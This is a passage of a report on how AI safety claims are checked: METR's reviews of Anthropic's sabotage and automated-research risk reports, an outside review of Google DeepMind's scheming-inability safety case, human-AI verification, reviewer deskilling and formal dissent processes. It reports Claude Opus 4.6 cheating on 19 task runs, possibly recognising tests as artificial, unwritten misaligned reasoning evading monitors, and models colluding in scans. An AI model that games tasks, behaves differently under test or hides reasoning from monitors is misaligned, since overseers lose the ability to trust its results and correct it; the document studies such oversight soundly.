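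METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, so Anthropic was too confident that its tests and monitors would detect this. METR thought the redactions in the public report were small and justified. Over several drafts, its list of issues shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, largely because Anthropic had addressed them. Bowman and colleagues also say the exercise led to changes in model training meant to keep written reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

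### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic asked METR to review a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review took three weeks. The main dispute in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* is about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely the tests were to detect bad behavior if it existed. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognize some tests as artificial. It also knew of mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed. For example, METR found 19 runs of its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the two sets of runs are not strictly comparable.

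METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and concluded that publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk. It learned more from Anthropic's private answers to over two dozen questions. Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training environments that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the environments, though a basic human review suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. It also disclosed methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage, on which Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than its published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

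A survey of 16 Anthropic employees caused problems in this review and the next, which covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But its system card showed that three participants had first answered that such replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic had contacted these five and reported that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

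For the later review, which ran from March 6 to April 27, METR obtained the survey questions and summaries of follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a real "no" was compatible with a 49% chance.

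METR found no redactions to comment on this time. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and clarify that the survey asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Its larger objections remained, including that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A dissent team working before the release would not have had the evidence from public use, so the same flaws would have justified a much stronger objection.

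### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. News outlets repeated the statement, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The number matters because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

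METR read a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

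The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. An approver who knew only the public wording would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

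The review was part of a larger investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it supplied internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the dates when models became available to most employees. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

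Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores made that explanation hard to defend. METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so even private data left a lot of room for argument.

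Readers cannot repeat most of the check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, generally did not depend on redacted information. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions need not matter inside the company, where the approver can see what METR saw, but they matter a great deal if a dissenter wants to appeal to anyone outside.

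It is hard to tell what this review changed. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based the announcement on its own expectations. Cotra notes that before METR published, Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A METR review can also be much shallower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, as it could with the two spring reviews, but did not. METR's access has since widened, and six of its employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal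 AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

METR used AI in at least some of this work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units of AI use that developers bill for, and that METR spent them mostly on data analysis for the acceleration assessment. METR's accounts of how it conducted the three earlier reviews do not mention AI tools. In a separate post about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers, METR's Thomas Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Using a developer's own model to examine that developer is a small problem when the model does calculations that anyone can rerun, but it would be a bigger one if the model also chose which documents the reviewers read.

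### Checking Google DeepMind's argument from outside

Another group, with almost no access, reviewed the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

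*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

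The reviewers could test the reasoning. Each first read the case alone and listed concerns. Later, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticized the other's work. They looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth, and found them easily. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, but if a careless change can get past ordinary controls, a malicious one might too.

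They could also compare claims with the sources cited for them. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found only a short analogy, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

They could not check anything about Google itself. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5, which teams would use the model, or who would supervise those teams. They also could not tell whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory. They had no access to any systematic hazard analysis that Google DeepMind may have done. They had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

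Barrett's group might well have spotted METR's objection about unwritten reasoning, because finding it mostly requires thinking hard about the argument. But careful reading alone would not have revealed the miscounted survey answer or the mistake about training pressure. A dissent team can therefore give objections about logic to any competent critic, including people without security clearance for the raw data. An objection about facts should go to someone who can open the records without relying on the staff whose claim is in dispute. METR asked good questions but often lacked that access, and many of the replies it received were Anthropic's own summaries.

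Anthropic's Stress-Testing team can get internal records more easily, but its members work for the company whose report they are judging. The obvious arrangement is for an outsider to choose which records to request and an insider to retrieve them.

### When a person and an AI check together

AI assistants can search far more records than either kind of reviewer, but letting an assistant do the checking and having a person approve the result is risky because of automation bias. The person may accept a false finding, as the reviewers of AI-generated video ads probably sometimes did, or may not look at the records at all because the assistant found nothing. The second error is more dangerous in a safety review, since an approver can easily mistake a lack of findings for evidence that nothing is wrong. People can also ignore a correct finding, as the auditors in the sabotage experiment by Shenoy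 and colleagues did.

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

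The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an assistant correctly judges 80% of objections as valid or invalid, a person correctly judges 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 56% of objections and both wrong on 6%. They will disagree on the other 38%, with the assistant right on 24% and the person on 14%. If the person settles each disagreement and picks the right side with probability *q*, the pair's accuracy is

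0.56 + 0.38*q*

The pair beats the assistant's 80% only if *q*, the share of disagreements in which the person picks the correct answer, is greater than 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. Settling disagreements by coin toss would give 75%, which is worse than the assistant alone. If the person opens the records behind each disagreement and picks correctly 90% of the time, the pair reaches about 90%.

Shared blind spots lower the maximum accuracy a person can reach by checking only disagreements with the assistant. Suppose the assistant and the person are as accurate as before but are both wrong on 15% of objections. They now disagree on only 20%, and even a person who settled every disagreement correctly would reach just 85% accuracy, because checking only disagreements would never uncover the errors they share.

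Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing an AI's advice, and few divided a job into parts. Newer studies suggest that the division matters. In OpenAI's work on code review, people made CriticGPT's critiques more reliable by deleting bugs it had invented. The auditors in the sabotage experiment had a more open-ended job, and even with AI help they did no better than a model working alone. Adding a person to an AI check may therefore not improve it.

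A dissent team should therefore let AI do the tasks it does better than people, such as matching numbers across thousands of files, and people should not casually override the results. People should judge whether a record is relevant to a claim, and they need to see the record itself to do so.

### A checking procedure

No published study has tested a complete procedure for checking objections to an AI release. The procedure below is a proposal based on the reviews and experiments above.

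| Step | What AI can do | What a person should do | What a second model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Draft the wording | Approve it | Little |
| Find the source record | Search and give the exact location | Confirm that it is the original | Something, if the first search fails |
| Reproduce the figure | Write and run the calculation | Check the definitions | Little, with the same data and definitions |
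| Look for contrary records | Most of the searching | Suggest places to look and question staff | Most, if it comes from another developer and searches separately |
| Open the originals | Nothing, beyond displaying them | Read them before seeing the AI's verdict | Nothing |
| Record the result | Fill in the entry | Correct it and sign it | Little |

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees is a convenient example, because METR completed some of these steps and could not complete others.

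The team should word the objection so that a record could prove it wrong. "Anthropic counted someone as a 'no' who never gave that answer" is specific enough, while "The survey is unconvincing" is too vague. The team should also write down what evidence would lead it to withdraw the objection.

Whoever checks an objection needs to find the source record. For the survey, that is the 16 completed forms and the follow-up messages. The sentence in the risk report and the figures in the system card are both accounts of the survey. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages, so it had to trust Anthropic about what they contained.

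The record also has to address the specific claim being checked. In October 2026, Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls about how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. The polls are a primary record of how productive people felt. METR treated them as very loose evidence and concluded that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before. An assistant that matched records to claims by topic might have offered the polls as proof that the models were improving much faster than that.

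In the survey, 11 people gave the most reassuring answer at first, 4 more did so after the follow-up and 1 never did, so anyone can check the figure of 15 out of 16 by hand. With a large dataset, the assistant should write a short program that others can rerun, instead of reading the files and reporting a total. A second model given the same file and definitions will mostly reproduce the first one's answer, along with any error in the file, so it is more useful for a person to ask what the categories mean. Someone who asked this about the survey would have learned that a "no" covered anything from 0% to just under 50%.

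The team should now look for records that contradict its own objection, such as a later message in which the missing respondent answers the question. An AI assistant can do this in a fresh session with instructions to refute the objection. The search has to treat evidence on both sides the same way. Anthropic followed up with the five people whose answers implied more risk, which could only make the result more reassuring. It could also have asked some of the other 11 whether they had understood the threshold.

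Another model is worth using to check an objection against the primary evidence, because different models often find different things. In its March review, METR recommended using several models for important scans of training environments, ideally with people verifying the models' judgments, so that less damage would result if one model missed something or models colluded. The second model has to search the records itself. People can also look for evidence that is not in any file, as METR tried to do with its interviews.

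A person should read every record that the objection relies on and write down what each one shows before looking at the assistant's conclusion. The person who raised the objection should not be the only reader, because they probably want it to be true. Whoever will present the objection to the approver needs to have read the records too. Reading records regularly may also help dissenters stay skilled at judging them.

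When there are too many records to read, the team should include a random sample of those the assistant did not flag. As with discarded objections, a small sample proves little. In the invented case of the 500 coding jobs, the dissenter read 30 of the 460 jobs the assistant had not flagged and found nothing wrong. Even if the dissenter chose them at random and 42 of the 460 were bad, the chance of missing all 42 would be about 5%. The dissenter was therefore right to tell the approver that the problem occurred in "at least" 11 jobs. If a sample of *n* records contains no problems, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 records.

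The dissent team's log should state whether the objection was right, right but about a smaller problem than the team first thought, wrong, or impossible to check. It should also list the records and who read them. METR labeled some issues in its March review "resolved by private correspondence", which at least tells readers that Anthropic gave an answer they cannot see. The log could also note whether the checker saw the original record, a summary of it, or only an assurance from staff. It could do the same for the developer's reply to an objection, since "negligible training pressure" was an assurance that stood only until METR asked for the details.

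## Do human dissenters keep the expertise to judge AI-raised objections?

In the earlier example of an assistant that judges 80% of objections correctly, a person who settled 90% of disagreements correctly raised the pair's accuracy to about 90%. If that person later settled only 60% of them correctly, the pair's accuracy would fall to 79%, slightly below the assistant's 80% alone.

Dissenters could lack the expertise to judge AI-raised objections for three reasons. They may lose a skill because they stop practicing it. They may never learn it because an assistant did that part of the job from their first day. Or they may keep the skill but know too little about the current systems. Someone who ran evaluations by hand two years ago may still read logs well but not know that the new grader receives only the end of each transcript.

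No published study appears to have measured any of these problems among people who review frontier AI models. The evidence comes from industrial plants, medicine and programming.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes all three problems in operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automated the routine work and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained their skill.

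Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as manual control. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even skilled operators needed up-to-date knowledge of the plant, so manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

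A person also has trouble checking a machine that does the job better. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A dissenter whose assistant has compared thousands of logs is in much the same position.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and focused mostly on failures that operators had to handle in seconds or minutes. A dissent team usually has days or weeks and can reopen the records, so slow reactions matter little. Her point about diagnosis is more relevant here, because a dissenter also has to work out what went wrong from incomplete evidence.

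### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether the system was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

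Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science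 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

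Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and the researchers argued that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a few months. They made this argument against the possibility that an unrelated trend over time explained the result, but it also makes rapid forgetting unlikely. They suggest that reliance on AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Extra training would do little about that, so a dissenter with the same problem might benefit more from knowing that someone will check their work.

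### Learning to program with AI

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

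The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is the part of programming closest to a dissenter's job. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Groups that had it write or debug their code averaged 24% to 39%, while groups that asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged 65% to 86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions.

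The experiment lasted about an hour, and its participants did not need to learn the library for their jobs. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect learning to suffer more with agents that do more of the work.

Another experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), did test an agent. It had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend the game without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better, despite starting from better code.

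Some of those questions asked students to recognize parts of their code, which is easier for whoever wrote it. The agent's users did not show the same clear disadvantage on questions about how the game would behave if the code changed. Dissenters need that kind of reasoning more than memory for details, so the result is less alarming for a dissent team than the overall score suggests. Students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, which supports recruiting dissenters who have the relevant skills.

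Interviews and surveys agree with the experiments, though they record what people believe about their own learning. Most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, in which about two-thirds of the studies reported superficial learning from over-reliance, but it also cites evidence that some beginners use generated code to help them understand.

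AI can also teach if designed to. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system built for learning. In a study based on the bar examination for lawyers, which relied mainly on social scenarios, its users learned 0.56 standard deviations more than users of an ordinary assistant (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over an AI instructed to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study measured immediate learning, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. A new dissenter could still reasonably ask an assistant to explain how a test works before asking what is wrong with it.

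### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Future dissenters will mostly be people who have trained and tested models, and AI now does much of that work. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, so choosing what to try next may not remain a human task either.

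In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. None of the work measured was fully autonomous.

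When AI leads a task on this scale, it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, which is the job Bainbridge worried about. The figures rely on Claude's judgment of its own role, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the speed of the change matters more for a dissent team. Someone who left hands-on work in February would have worked with a process that looked quite different by August. Out-of-date knowledge will therefore probably trouble the team sooner than lost skills or a shortage of trained recruits.

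OpenAI reports a similar shift. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once typed all his code by hand and refused even autocomplete, but now says that "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore", according to Hvylya's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

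OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. People will therefore keep getting practice with inference code for now, but they may get much less practice at watching training runs, which is how many of them learned to recognize a faulty one.

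Expertise is still useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. People also made most of the decisions about what to do. But these results do not show how the next generation will gain the expertise that these people already have. Ordinary code review may not provide it. Programmers' answers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggest that they review less of one another's code when they work with AI, and reviewing a colleague's code is one way to keep up with how a system works.

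### Practice, rotation and questioning

The simplest remedy is for dissenters to read some evidence before an assistant comments on it. This would protect their independence and give them practice, but practice alone may not be enough. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. A doctor seldom finds out which growths an examination missed. A dissenter could get more feedback by reading 20 logs alone, writing down a judgment on each, and then comparing those judgments with the assistant's findings and the results of later checks.

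The company would also have to enforce the rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Employees with a release deadline would have at least as much reason to cheat, so they should do their unaided readings on a computer without an assistant.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Dissenters could similarly spend a few weeks at a time building and running evaluations. This is the best of these remedies for out-of-date knowledge, because dissenters can't learn what has changed by practicing on old records. One rotation a year may be too few, given how quickly Anthropic's work changed in 2026.

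However, a rotation could easily turn into a few weeks of supervising agents. Dissenters should do part of the work by hand, even if that is slower, and fix their own errors. They should also stay out of the review of any test they helped build. Rotations would be a considerable burden on a small team, which would often have someone missing.

Experienced staff could also write down what they know for the assistant to use. Developers interviewed for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) already put their judgment into specifications and success criteria for AI. Such records would preserve some knowledge when people leave, but no set of instructions covers every failure. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

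Oral questioning can show whether a dissenter understands an objection or has only read the assistant's summary. Balepur and colleagues asked what a piece of code was for and what would happen if it changed, and a dissenter's colleagues could ask similar questions. In the invented case of the 500 coding jobs, they could ask what one of the 11 bad logs looked like, or how the result might change if the model had more time to finish. The dissenter would answer without notes from the assistant. Preparing for such questions may also help the dissenter learn, since Shen and Tamkin cite research in which interviewing students about their code helped them learn. But questioning covers only objections that someone has already raised, and a fluent speaker may seem to understand more than they do.

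### Planting flaws

Seeded flaws can test whether dissenters notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Airports test security screeners in a similar way through threat-image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Otherwise it records a miss. This gives screeners practice and feedback on threats they would rarely see in real luggage.

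Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Threat-image projection avoids this problem by adding images of threats to scans of bags, without making the scanner less reliable. A dissent team could do the same by planting flaws in copies of draft system cards and test records.

Testing whether people can judge AI-raised objections is harder, because someone also has to plant false objections in the assistant's list. This could make dissenters distrust the assistant, a problem close to the one Bainbridge warned about. Some distrust would be healthy, given the risk of automation bias, but dissenters who redo all of the assistant's work lose the time the assistant was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the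 decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The team should therefore know in advance that a few objections are false, and learn which ones soon after judging them.

Someone outside the team should plant the flaws, keep a list of them, and make sure none reaches the approver. The test also needs sound passages and valid objections, because otherwise a dissenter who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

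Flaws that are too hard or too easy to find can also hide a decline in expertise. If people find only 17% of the flaws, as the auditors did in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, a decline would be hard to detect. If the flaws are very easy, people may keep finding them long after they have begun to miss subtle ones.

### How many flaws does a test need?

Suppose a team finds 16 of 20 seeded flaws, or 80%. Its true detection rate could be higher or lower, because another 20 flaws might have suited it better or worse. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

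[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share found (0.8), *n* is the number of flaws (20) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If the team finds 14 of 20 the following year, nobody can tell whether its skills have declined or it was unlucky.

The number of flaws needed in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ is roughly

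7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Fall in the true detection rate | Flaws needed in each test |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |

A team that tests itself on 20 flaws every three months would need more than three and a half years to collect 290 results for the first period, and just as long for the second. Both the staff and the models would have changed by then.

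Giving the same 20 flaws to five people produces 100 results, but these are less informative than results on 100 separate flaws, because all five people may miss a hard flaw. The effective number of results is 100 ÷ (1 + 4*r*), where *r* is the correlation between people's results on the same flaw. If *r* is 0.2, the 100 results are about as informative as 56 independent ones. Several developers could learn more by pooling results from a shared set of flaws, provided they kept the set secret from their staff and models.

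A small test can still detect a large drop in a team's detection rate. If the team is known to find 80% of flaws usually, at that rate it would find 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time, so the company could treat any such score as a warning. A fall in the true rate to 50% would trigger the warning about 87% of the time, but a fall to 70% would trigger it only 23% of the time.

After an alarm, the team may be able to find the cause by looking at which flaws people missed. If a veteran misses a kind of flaw they used to catch, they have probably lost some skill or stopped paying attention. If only recent recruits miss it, they may never have learned to look for it. If everyone misses flaws that involve a new grader or training method, the team needs more time with the current systems.

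## Can human dissenters press an objection that an AI assistant raised?

A dissenter who understands an objection and has checked it still needs standing to get an answer from the approver. Standing has three parts. The first is the formal right to file an objection, receive a written answer and appeal. The second is access to the evidence and to the people who decide. The third is credibility, which affects whether those people take the objection seriously or look for a way around it.

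An AI assistant may have access to more evidence than any single employee, but it has no formal rights, and some approvers will dismiss whatever it produces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have run formal dissent processes for more than twenty years. Both agencies designed these processes for human experts, and none of the cases below began with an objection from an AI assistant.

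### Filing a dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States. Its employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion against a position that the agency has already adopted. The directive that NRC (2023) issued for this process sets out these steps:

1. The filer normally talks to a supervisor or the responsible managers first. The agency expects this to settle most disagreements.
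2. The filer submits a form that identifies the position, explains the opposing view and describes what could happen if the agency ignores it. The filer can also nominate reviewers.
3. A program manager decides whether the filing qualifies and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick solution.
4. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One member comes from the filer's list. No member should have authority over the filer, and the agency tries to avoid anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
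5. The panel and the filer agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews people and reports its recommendations.
6. A senior manager makes the decision and explains it to the filer in writing. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
7. An employee who is dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

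Under the directive, panels are to disregard the filer's qualifications and possible motives. By the same reasoning, it should not matter whether a person or an AI assistant first thought of an objection. But a person has to file it, answer the panel's questions and decide whether to appeal. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file as a surrogate and relay messages. If nobody knows who the filer is, the agency won't treat the filing as a Differing Professional Opinion and may refer it to investigators.

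A separate process, non-concurrence, covers drafts still under review, which makes it closer to what a dissent team does before a release. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC report, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before the objection had been fully evaluated. A similar loophole could arise in AI reviews when a launch date is near.

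The NRC's formal dissent processes were slow. The target for a Differing Professional Opinion was 135 business days, more than six months, and non-concurrences typically took 59. In March 2026 the NRC cut the targets to 11–21 and 11–15 business days, respectively (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). It now ranks each filing by importance to safety, declines to reopen issues it has already addressed, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days, which suggests that a formal answer need not take months, though two cases cannot show whether faster reviews are as thorough. Even 11 business days is a long time for an AI developer. Anthropic published the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 twelve days apart, so a dissent team would have to file while the evidence was still coming in.

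The number of objections is a bigger obstacle. NRC staff use the two processes about ten times a year at most, and managers still considered them burdensome enough to need streamlining. An assistant might raise 400 objections in an afternoon, and an approver could not provide a panel and a written decision for each one. If the right to an answer applies only to objections that a person has checked and chosen to file, the approver's workload stays manageable. The rule against reopening old issues would also help, because assistants tend to repeat themselves, but it needs an exception for significant new evidence, like the one in the 2023 directive.

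### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA created its formal dissent process after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Technical authorities, who are responsible for engineering, safety or health, guide the dissent through the process.

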